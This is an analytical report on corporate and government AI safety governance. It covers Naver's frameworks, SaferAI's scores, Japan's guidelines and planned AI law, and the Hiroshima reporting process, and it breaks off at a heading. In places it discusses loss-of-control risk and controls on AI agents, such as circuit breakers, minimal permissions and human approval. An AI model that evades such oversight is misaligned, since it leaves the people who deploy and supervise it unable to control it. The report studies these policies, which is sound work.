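To address the risk of loss of control, Naver sorts AI systems by how advanced they are. "Hyperscale" AI needs no regular evaluation. "Frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years, is evaluated every three months, or sooner if its performance has increased sixfold. Naver has put off setting a schedule for "future" AI until such systems exist.

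For misuse, Naver considers whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. Naver can release a general-purpose system with a low need, and monitors it afterwards. If the need is high, Naver withholds the system until it has added protections. It provides a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and does not deploy one with a high need. For example, if Naver found that a general chatbot could help with nerve agents, it would withhold the chatbot until it had restricted that ability. If it had built a model specifically for work on toxic chemicals and could not make it safe, it would not deploy the model.

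Staff from different teams then discuss the risk in the Future AI Center. A working group on risk management chooses which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the decision.

Naver probably took the sixfold threshold in its testing schedule from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's first framework, published a month before Naver's, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy also used three months, but with a fourfold increase. Naver applied the sixfold threshold to performance instead of computing power, which makes the rule hard to follow, since a model that already answers 40% of questions correctly cannot answer six times as many correctly. Naver adds that computing power can serve as an indicator, and the rule only really works if read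 that way.

Anthropic's version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, makes a useful comparison.

| | Naver, 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Naver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Harm to life, economic value or fair treatment |
| How systems are sorted | By technical level, then by purpose and need for guardrails | By capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | By field of use, breadth of use and likely impact |
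| When evaluation is repeated | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | Continuing after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Who decides | The board or its risk committee | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | The board |
| What follows the worst result | No deployment | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | An impact assessment before launch and further tests after it |

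The main difference is how the two frameworks classify models. Anthropic's thresholds describe abilities that testers can at least try to check for. Naver names no test or score that would make the need for guardrails "high", so two of its teams could classify the same model differently, and the framework would give them no way to decide which was right. One advantage of Naver's process is that the board makes the final decision, whereas Anthropic left it to a chief executive who was also responsible for running the company.

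*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* looks for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks. G42's has all nine, Naver's first framework has five and Cohere's has four. Naver's lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. It is also the only one of the twelve that does not cover protecting model weights.

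Naver published its framework well before the deadline, but left out the promises it had made in Seoul to secure model weights and to stop development as well as deployment. Its thresholds are easier to defend, because the Seoul commitments allow companies to define them by the setting in which a model is used. Even so, an outsider could not tell when a Naver model had crossed one.

### The turn from models to services

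On 7 July 2026, Naver replaced all this with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (Naver, 2026), which covers services instead of models. Naver gives three reasons: the same model carries different risks in different services; many services now combine several models, some from other companies; and Korea's AI Basic Act had come into force in January.

The new framework combines three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination) with three groups that could be harmed (users, the public and the wider AI service ecosystem). Staff rate each service. If a service is in a field the Act defines as high-risk and its likely impact is high, it gets an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. A narrow service with a low impact gets basic protections and fixes as problems appear. An AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026,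 guides service teams through a review that runs from planning until after launch.

Naver dropped the scale for loss of control, the three-month cycle and the "do not deploy" box. It still says it will use test results to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, so presumably a service can fail. But it does not publish the standards or say what happens to a service that fails.

Much of this looks like sensible adaptation. Naver's services have tens of millions of users, and a shopping assistant that recommends a dangerous product is a more immediate worry than the disempowerment of humanity. Naver's commercial position may also have mattered. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud failed to get past the first round of the government's project to build an independent Korean foundation model, which could have made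 services look like the safer business.

However, the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Naver explains what it added to the new framework but not why it left out loss of control. The omission is odd because the framework also discusses agents, which reason and act for users with some independence.

Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause five months earlier, so Naver could have been imitating it. But Naver's reasons do not fit that explanation, because they were about its own products, whereas Anthropic's were about its competitors.

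The 2024 framework might soon have been useful. In September 2026, the government chose Naver Cloud to develop AI for cybersecurity (김, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*). The company will build one model for attack and another for defence, using its own HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE. Under the 2024 rules, the attack model would clearly have been a special-purpose system, which Naver could have offered only to authorised users or not deployed at all. The 2026 rules have no category for systems designed to be dangerous. Naver may well handle the project carefully under its government contract, but not because of the 2026 framework.

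### Signs that Naver uses its framework

Naver (2024) described HyperCLOVA X as "a frontier AI model" on its website in August 2024. Its own rules then required it to evaluate the model every three months, or about eight times before the new framework. The new framework reports no results from any such evaluations. Naver may have done the tests and kept the results private, so it is unknown whether it followed the schedule.

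Naver also did safety work that came too early to be a result of its framework. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024) included tests for harmlessness in Korean and English. In the same month, Naver held a public red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to make language models fail in seven areas, including cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reported that Naver had set up its Future AI Center under the chief executive that January, and put the center leader's team at about 100 people. Some of this work would surely have continued without the framework.

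The evidence for the 2026 framework is better. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver used the new review process at every stage, from design to launch, of AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June. In September, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) reported that Naver had published a progress report with examples of the framework being used in its services. *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (이데일리, 2026) highlights 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks.

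If Naver spread its ten thousand checks evenly, each risk got about 90. Even if all 90 answers were clean, the failure rate could still be around 3%, which would mean many failures for a service with millions of users. The checks are still substantial work, and they place Naver at the operation level for its services. The evidence would be stronger if Naver described a launch it had postponed or redesigned because of a check, but Lee mentions none in the account of AI Tab.

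### LG, SK Telecom and Kakao

None of these three companies signed the Seoul commitments or appears on METR's list. Their published policies are closer to corporate ethics than to frontier safety frameworks. LG AI Research reports every year on how it applies its AI ethics principles, and SK Telecom has published principles for governing AI. LG's position matters more now that EXAONE is going into Naver's cybersecurity project, because anything LG learned about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would be useful to Naver.

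Kakao published an AI safety initiative in October 2024 and has since turned to agents, though this work is still mostly at the planning stage. Its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, told a developers' conference in October 2026 that the company was building a system to detect, assess and respond to AI risks, and would soon add technical measures for detecting them to its services (박, 2026, *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*).

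유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, describes Naver and Kakao as moving in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since all four now add outside checks to their own. Naver and Kakao may be imitating the other two, but all four have also started to sell agents that can act on a user's behalf, which could have led each company to seek outside checks.

### SaferAI's scores

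SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. For each framework and criterion, SaferAI published a score, the reasoning behind it, quotations from the framework and a suggested improvement.

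| Framework | SaferAI's score | METR's elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | |
| Naver (2024 version) | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 |

All the companies scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion, which was only 54%. In governance the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, so a typical company could improve a great deal by borrowing from its peers. Borrowing would help less in risk analysis, where the ceiling was 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to analyse risk well.

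Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve companies had nothing on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept many of its promises. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

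They also complain that companies weaken commitments without recording or justifying the change. Naver has a small problem of this kind. The current copy of its 2024 framework lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, although Naver founded the center only in March 2026. Naver must therefore have edited the document, which gives only its original date.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only the text of the frameworks. Anthropic scored 34% and Naver 10%, which shows only that Anthropic promised more and in greater detail. Frameworks also earn credit for including a commitment, whatever its quality, and a different team would have given somewhat different scores.

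There is much less evidence about how companies act in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to assess how fully eight developers had implemented their frameworks. It relied partly on the companies' own survey answers, was inconclusive in some cases, and did not cover Naver, G42 or Cohere.

SaferAI's standard is also aspirational. Nuclear operators developed their practices over decades and after real accidents, and a company with a three-year-old model has not had the chance to do the same. A score of 34% therefore does not mean what it would on a school exam, and the companies' ranking is more informative than their percentages.

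G42's place in that order needs some caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework. Even without favouritism, an adviser is likely to recommend the features it believes a good framework should have, then look for the same features when grading the result. Readers can check the grading against the published quotations, and METR's count also places G42 well above Naver and Cohere. But METR looks for many of the same features, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

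### Location, size or expert help

A company's location explains whether it published a framework better than it explains the framework's score. G42's framework scored above the median, and Naver's and Cohere's scored below it. Three frameworks drawn at random from the twelve would include at least two from the lower half 50% of the time, so this result is no evidence that frameworks written outside the United States are at a disadvantage. Later results on safety in general are also mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies (xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe), with Mistral in last place.

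Company size predicts the scores no better. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA were all far larger than Anthropic in 2025 but scored lower, while Naver is much larger than Cohere and scored two points higher. The number of people working on severe risks might be a better predictor, but SaferAI did not measure it.

Expert help is the explanation that best fits the few known cases. G42 had it and did much better than the other two companies outside the United States. The leading American labs employ many of the specialists who developed these ideas, so expertise may also partly explain their lead. In that case, location would matter indirectly, by affecting whom a company can hire or consult. The gap could widen if companies with frontier models are increasingly drawing up test methods and safety standards, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*.

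But G42 had other reasons to write a strong framework. It depended on American chips, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. It therefore needed to look trustworthy to the US government, and it might have hired advisers for that purpose. If so, their help would be a result of American pressure as well as a cause of the good score.

Twelve cases are too few to separate these explanations. Only three of the companies are outside the United States, and the one known to have had SaferAI's help also has the strongest American ties. The sample also leaves out every company that published nothing. The three foreign frameworks average 14%, but if the six foreign signatories without one counted as zero, the average would fall below 5% and location would look very important. They should count as zero if they failed to write a framework they needed, but not if they reasonably decided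 that they had no frontier model to write one for.

An experiment would be more informative than another round of scoring. An organisation such as METR or SaferAI could offer drafting help to a randomly chosen half of the companies that still have no framework, and have someone else grade the results. Because so few signatories of the Seoul commitments still lack a framework, the organisation would have to recruit well beyond them, perhaps starting with developers in Japan and India.

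## Japan's guidelines and the move towards binding duties

Japanese companies did not join the Seoul commitments, but their government wrote one set of guidelines for every company that develops, sells or uses AI. Parliament passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025, and in November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would introduce penalties.

### Soft law, self-regulation and unenforced law

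Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and pledges that set expectations without legal penalties. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance, as Anthropic does with its safety framework. The two can be combined, as in the Seoul commitments, which left each company to write its own framework.

Soft law, such as a guideline, differs from an unenforced law even when companies face no penalty for ignoring either. A company that ignores an unenforced law has still broken it, and the government could start enforcing it at any time. The government would have to pass a law before it could enforce a guideline. Guidelines can still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company was careless may consider what they recommended.

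Japanese ministries have long steered companies through requests called administrative guidance. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining, but a company may still feel pressure to comply if it will soon need the same ministry's approval for something else.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's communications and economy ministries write the AI Guidelines for Business together, and the country's AI Safety Institute helps run the revisions. The first version, published in April 2024, merged three older sets of ministry guidelines. It has ten principles for everyone, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and further advice for three roles. Developers build AI models and systems, providers turn them into services, and users apply those services in their business. A company can have more than one role, or all three, but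 the roles don't include consumers.

Under the guidelines, developers should check their training data, test their systems and document how they built them. Providers should keep to the uses the developer intended, explain the system's limits to customers and watch for new weaknesses. Users should stay within the purposes the provider set, take care with the personal data they enter and judge for themselves whether to rely on the output. For the Indian hospital's booking assistant, the lab that trained Heron would be the developer, the software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the user.

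Some of the Guidelines' content comes from abroad. Under the Guidelines, developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code. The ministries based their classification of risks partly on NIST's risk management framework (日本時事新聞, *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開*, 2026). The annex has more than twenty risk headings, including poisoned training data, false answers, leaked secrets, overreliance, disinformation and energy use. Most of these are everyday business risks, unlike those in the frontier labs' frameworks.

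The annex also advises companies to weigh each listed risk against the benefit and use AI actively, rather than treat the risk as a reason to stop developing or using AI. A Japanese company could therefore follow this advice carefully without deciding which test result would make it withdraw a product, a decision that a frontier safety framework would require.

### The next version and AI agents

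The ministries revise the Guidelines about once a year. The current version, 1.2, appeared on 31 March 2026 and was the first to define AI agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on their own to reach a goal. It also covers physical AI, such as robots that decide for themselves how to move. But the ministries added the advice on agents to older text about chatbots, and they now acknowledge that the result is basic and poorly organised.

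On 30 October 2026, they showed an expert panel a plan for the next version, due in late March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) describes how the plan divides the work among the three roles. The table gives three of the proposed measures.

| Measure | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may do | Restricts the data the model can draw on | Gives the agent as few tools and permissions as possible | Checks regularly whether the agent has exceeded its permissions |
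| Stop abnormal behaviour | Builds in a "circuit breaker" that halts the system | Monitors the whole service | Sets out in advance how to stop the agent |
| Keep a human in the loop | Designs the model for human approval | Adds functions such as approval requests in the chat | Designs the approval procedure |

A haulage company in Nagoya might let an agent pay its invoices. The provider can make the agent ask for approval before each payment, but only the haulage company can decide who approves it and above what sum. If one clerk gets 400 requests a day, the clerk will soon approve them all without reading them. The company would then nominally have a human in the loop but very little protection. A sensible company might instead let the agent pay small, regular bills alone and have the clerk approve only large payments and payments to new suppliers.

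Version 1.2 already recommended human approval and minimal permissions, but it didn't make clear who was responsible for them. The new division of responsibilities should make gaps easier to find. It also gives users many tasks, including checking logs, writing procedures for escalating problems and training staff. 日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local governments could manage them all, and the ministries have asked their panel which items would be too difficult.

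The ministries based their measures on agents and robots partly on joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, and also drew on NIST's framework and the Japanese institute's testing guide. So American practice is reaching Japanese firms through these measures, but much of it comes from government security agencies rather than the frontier labs.

Companies help to write the Guidelines. The communications ministry's panel has 32 members, including staff from Fujitsu, SoftBank, NEC, Google and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, along with academics, lawyers and consumer representatives. A smaller group, which began meeting in August 2026, is rewriting the ten pages on risk, and its members include people from Rakuten and the insurer Tokio Marine. This probably makes the advice more practical, and companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to draft.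 But they may also keep out rules they would find expensive. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens, because the risk group kept the working papers from its first three meetings private and its minutes don't record who argued for what. 日本時事新聞 points out that, under the group's own charter, it should normally publish its papers.

### How many companies use the Guidelines

A survey in October and November 2025 of companies in five associations, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, found that 81% knew of the Guidelines and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% the year before. If every company that used the Guidelines also knew of them, about 43% of the companies that knew of them did not use them.

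These figures are probably too high for Japanese business as a whole, since a company that joins a deep learning association is more interested in AI than most. 日本時事新聞 does not give the number of respondents, so the rise in use is hard to interpret. A rise of six percentage points could easily be chance if 300 companies responded each year, but probably not if 1,000 did.

"Use" is also a broad word. A company could reasonably say that it used the Guidelines whether it copied the ten principles onto its website or rebuilt its release process around them. On the five-level scale, copying the principles counts as adopting a document, while rebuilding the release process may count as reaching operation. The survey therefore shows that the Guidelines are well known among interested companies, but not how deeply those companies have adopted them.

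In October 2026, the ministries started a much wider survey through 32 organisations under their supervision, with local governments also taking part. It could easily find lower awareness than the last survey, simply because more of the respondents will have little to do with AI. To learn how thoroughly respondents apply the guidelines, the ministries would need to ask when a recommended check last changed or delayed a service.

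### Why a company might follow them anyway

Ministries can promote a guideline and press companies that ignore it. In September 2024, for instance, a communications ministry official introduced the Guidelines at a cloud computing conference (小倉, 2024, *安全・安心なＡＩ利活用環境整備について*). The government is still issuing new soft law. According to *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (The Japan Times, 2026), guiding principles from August 2026 urge AI companies, including foreign ones that serve Japan, to disclose the data their systems learned from. Promotion by ministries may explain why so many companies know of the Guidelines, but their awareness is little evidence that the Guidelines changed what they do.

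Industry associations turn general advice into something a customer can check. In 2026 ASPIC, an association of Japanese cloud companies, created a certificate for services with built-in generative AI. A third party confirms that the provider discloses facts such as which model it uses and whether it trains on customers' data. ASPIC told the ministry's panel that it had designed the scheme to put government policy, and the Guidelines in particular, into concrete form. This is good evidence that the Guidelines influenced another organisation's rules, but weaker evidence that they influenced companies, because the 336 services ASPIC has certified come from its older cloud scheme, which dates from 2008.

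Government purchasing could put more pressure on suppliers. Japan's Digital Agency has a guideline for ministries that buy and use generative AI, and it is considering adding the new advice on agents once the AI Guidelines for Business include it. A software company seeking a ministry's business would then have a commercial reason to limit its agent's permissions. This is still a plan, and tender records would be needed to show whether suppliers had changed their products to win contracts.

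Reputation is the hardest influence to measure. The Guidelines' annex contains eleven accounts of good practice by named companies, which gives those companies good publicity. The ministries admit that too many of the examples come from technology companies and from developers and providers, so they show little of what an ordinary user does.

LY Corporation, which runs the LINE app, is by its own account at least at the organisation level, but not all of its progress can be credited to the Guidelines. It told the panel in October 2026 that it had an AI ethics unit, internal rules, an advice desk and compulsory training for all staff, and that it had consulted the Guidelines when turning its general policy into detailed rules. The Guidelines may well have shaped those rules, but they cannot have been the reason for the unit, which LY founded in October 2023, six months before the first version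 of the Guidelines and in the same month that the company was formed through a merger.

### The 2025 AI Act

Japan's AI Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Cabinet Office explains on its page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were anxious about its risks. The Act is meant to encourage innovation while dealing with those risks. It set up an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and provides for a national AI plan.

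Two articles matter most for companies, and neither has a penalty. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI should cooperate with national and local government policy. Article 16 lets the government gather information about AI development and use, and analyse cases in which improper use of AI infringed people's rights. Based on what it learns, the government can give companies guidance, advice and information and take "other necessary measures".

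The Act is an ordinary statute, but for companies it works much like soft law. It does give officials a legal basis for asking questions, which a guideline alone would not. A company that refuses to answer may have failed to cooperate under Article 7, but the government cannot fine it or order it to comply.

### The review that began in October 2026

The review was partly a response to more capable models. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported in June 2026 that the government was revising its national AI plan, about six months after adopting it. In the draft, the government stressed AI-assisted cyberattacks and had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. On 28 October, a seven-person working group began to review the law. Its members include the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

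日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises the record of that meeting, which gives the members' remarks without their names. One member said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 works in some places and not in others, and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. Article 16 is written for cases where somebody's rights have already been infringed, so a member asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only a possibility. The labs' own tests are meant for that situation, and a regulator would want to know if they showed, for example, that a model could shut down a power grid, even if it had not yet done so.

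The members also worried about going too far. Some did not want an AI law to cover problems already handled by privacy law or industry-specific rules, and some feared that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would become too cautious. There was also concern that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall on domestic companies alone. A developer in Tokyo might pay for tests and file reports while a foreign rival with no office in Japan ignored the rules. Japanese customers could still use the rival's model, perhaps at a lower price, and the law would have made the more careful company less competitive.

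On 11 November, officials presented a draft that would limit new binding law to AI systems that exceed a set level of capability and pose a risk on a specified list. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover all other cases. Providers of systems under the new law would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The government could recommend further measures and, if necessary, order them, with penalties for disobeying an order.

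A week later the working group added detail in an outline, which 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) describes. The specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The group also wants a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. The group rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI, and proposed indirect ones for companies that don't comply with government requests for reports or orders to act.

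Suppose criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital's computers in Sapporo. Under the proposals, the lab would have to report the incident, and the government could demand further information. If officials thought the safeguards were too weak, they could recommend stricter ones, then order them, and seek a penalty only if the lab disobeyed the order. They could not punish the lab just for skipping a red-team exercise before release. Companies could therefore choose their own methods, but a careless developer would face no penalty until the government had noticed the problem and intervened.

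Japan has not yet decided where to set the capability level. Officials compared the European and Californian laws, which set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model. A member objected that developers will need less and less computing for the same result, so the law should also take into account what a model can do. If Japan takes that advice, it will need something like the capability thresholds in the labs' frameworks, and people who can test models against them.

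On 27 November, a government panel outlined the bill. It would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would also create a duty to report serious incidents and a power to punish companies that disobey orders, according to a fuller version of the Jiji story, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a Kyodo news agency report, lists loss of control over AI among the threats that prompted the bill.

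Only Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, gives figures for the penalties: fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison. These figures are uncertain because the Jiji and Kyodo reports don't confirm them. Faisal also expects the government to submit the bill, which parliament could still change, in the session that opens in January 2027.

### What the companies asked for

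On 11 November, the working group heard from three American companies and three Japanese ones: the telecommunications group NTT, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that trains Japanese language models. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers submitted by Sakana AI and OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary. It published the other four, and 日本時事新聞 summarises all but NTT's.

Anthropic's Japanese company called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models, with binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept each other's tests and reports, and asked Japan to count a company's Hiroshima report towards its legal duties. Anthropic already publishes regular Risk Reports under its own policy, so its compliance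 costs would be lower than those of a competitor starting from nothing. This is a reason to ask other companies what their costs would be, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duty that a company would have to fulfil before offering a model. It wanted incident reports limited to, for example, cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It also asked for safety standards that apply to every company, whatever its size or country and whether or not it publishes its model weights, while Anthropic would exempt smaller developers.

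SB Intuitions wanted the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also warned that if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the burden.

The outline of 18 November has much in common with these requests. The working group wants to protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and keep Japan's rules compatible with foreign ones, and it would cover foreign services that have a certain number of users in Japan. Members had already raised the problem of foreign services on 28 October, two weeks before SB Intuitions did, so at least that part of the outline may not be a response to the companies. The outline also does not give Google everything it wanted, since the proposed duty to take safety measures would apply even without an incident.

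### Did soft law fail?

The strongest evidence that it did is a brief remark in the November outline that some companies had refused to cooperate with the government's inquiries under Article 16. The working group did not name the companies or the inquiries. Still, a government that relies on voluntary answers has a serious problem if the companies it most needs to hear from can decline. Guidelines are poorly suited to getting those answers, because a company with something embarrassing to hide has the most to gain from keeping quiet.

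Soft law plausibly made it easier to introduce binding duties. The Act requires the government to review how it is working and take further measures if necessary, so lawmakers had allowed for this possibility in 2025. At least four of the working group's seven members had attended a joint meeting of the government's AI advisory bodies in February 2025, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The officials' draft separates providers from users, much as the Guidelines do, and gives more work to an existing institute. This continuity may help explain how the government went from a first meeting to the outline of a bill in 30 days. But these facts are also consistent with the government having lost faith in soft law, since it would probably have called on the same experts and institute in that case.

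A change in the risk explains the bill's timing better than the refusals under Article 16 do. The Guidelines date from 2024, before Japanese officials were worrying about a model like Mythos. The working group cited growing concern since 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected AI behaviour, as well as the laws in Europe and California. Japan might have wanted binding duties for the most capable models even if every company had answered all its questions. On this view, the bill is mostly a response to more dangerous models, and the refusals made voluntary information gathering look inadequate.

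Knowing which companies refused would help show where soft law works. If they were all foreign, it may work reasonably well on companies that deal with Japanese ministries every week and badly on those that don't. If some were Japanese, even a close relationship with the ministries was not enough to get their cooperation. Until the government publishes the names, the refusals show only that soft law failed to get information from some companies, not that it failed to improve safety practice in Japanese business generally.

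The bill would change little for most Japanese companies if it passed. The working group thinks that the company providing the underlying model should be responsible for safety measures, and is wary of placing the same duties on companies that only build the model into their own services. NTT, Sakana AI or SB Intuitions might be covered if their models became capable enough. The haulage company in Nagoya would still have only the voluntary Guidelines on how to supervise its agent.

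## The Hiroshima process and its company reports

Anthropic had already published a Hiroshima report when it asked Japan to count such reports towards companies' legal duties. A Hiroshima report is a company's answers to a questionnaire about the Hiroshima code, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of rich countries, runs the questionnaire. NTT, Fujitsu and Infosys have answered the same questions as OpenAI and Google, so readers can compare their accounts directly, at least in principle.

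The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, at its summit in May 2023 and published its code of conduct on 30 October. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping to develop technical standards. Fifty-seven countries have since joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

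### Three actions and their American counterparts

In July 2023, three months before the code appeared, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Each commitment has a close counterpart among the code's 11 actions. The table compares three of the commitments with their counterparts.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | What the G7 changed |
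|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and discuss societal risks such as bias | Action 3: report "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Added accountability as a purpose and moved bias to the explanatory text |
| Security | Invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights | Action 6: invest in "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | Added physical security and extended the protection to the whole life of a system |
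| Labelling | Let users know whether "audio or visual content is AI-generated", through provenance data, watermarks or both | Action 7: use provenance tools such as watermarks "to enable users to identify AI-generated content" | Dropped the limit to sound and images, but added "where technically feasible" |

Two groups of officials are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same nine words about capabilities, limitations and domains of use. The security clauses in both texts also call for an insider threat programme in line with the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The code's other three actions, which cover risk management policies, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, have no separate American counterpart.

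The matching words show that the two texts share a source, and the dates suggest that the G7 took its wording from the White House. But the G7 talks may also have influenced the White House commitments. The Hiroshima process was already two months old when the White House announced the commitments, the United States helped negotiate both texts, and American officials had consulted Japan and other governments on the commitments beforehand.

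It is also hard to credit the labs with any particular phrase, because the White House negotiated the commitments with the seven companies and the finished text doesn't show who proposed what. Shared wording also can't show that a company in Osaka guards its model weights, or even that the seven signatories guard theirs. A set of terms and promises spread between governments, from one text to the other, but it still had to reach firms.

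### From 11 actions to 39 questions

At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire to monitor how companies apply the code, and opened it in February 2025. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven areas. Identifying risks, managing risks, and governing the company and its incidents have eight questions each. Transparency has five, labelling AI content has two, and safety research and benefits to society have four each. Companies answer nearly all of them in free text, with no page limit.

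Some of the American wording remained after this second move. One question is about reports on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and another about limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". A Japanese company that fills in the form therefore has to explain how it meets expectations that seven American companies first accepted in Washington.

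Companies also had a more direct influence on the questions. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the form. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as NEC and NTT from Japan, Mistral from France and SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the frontier safety frameworks. NTT was therefore answering questions it had helped to write, which makes the form a poor example of one-way spread from the labs. The companies' involvement may, however, have made the questions easier for firms like NTT to answer.

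The OECD publishes each report in full. Its submissions page warns that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* provides for some clerical checks, in which staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD may also delist an organisation that acted against its own report or knowingly gave false information. But since staff do not check the substance of the reports, an employee, a customer or a journalist would have to discover the falsehood.

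The OECD estimated that the form takes three to four hours to complete. One person may be able to collect existing policies in that time, but would have little left to check whether colleagues follow them.

### Version 2.0

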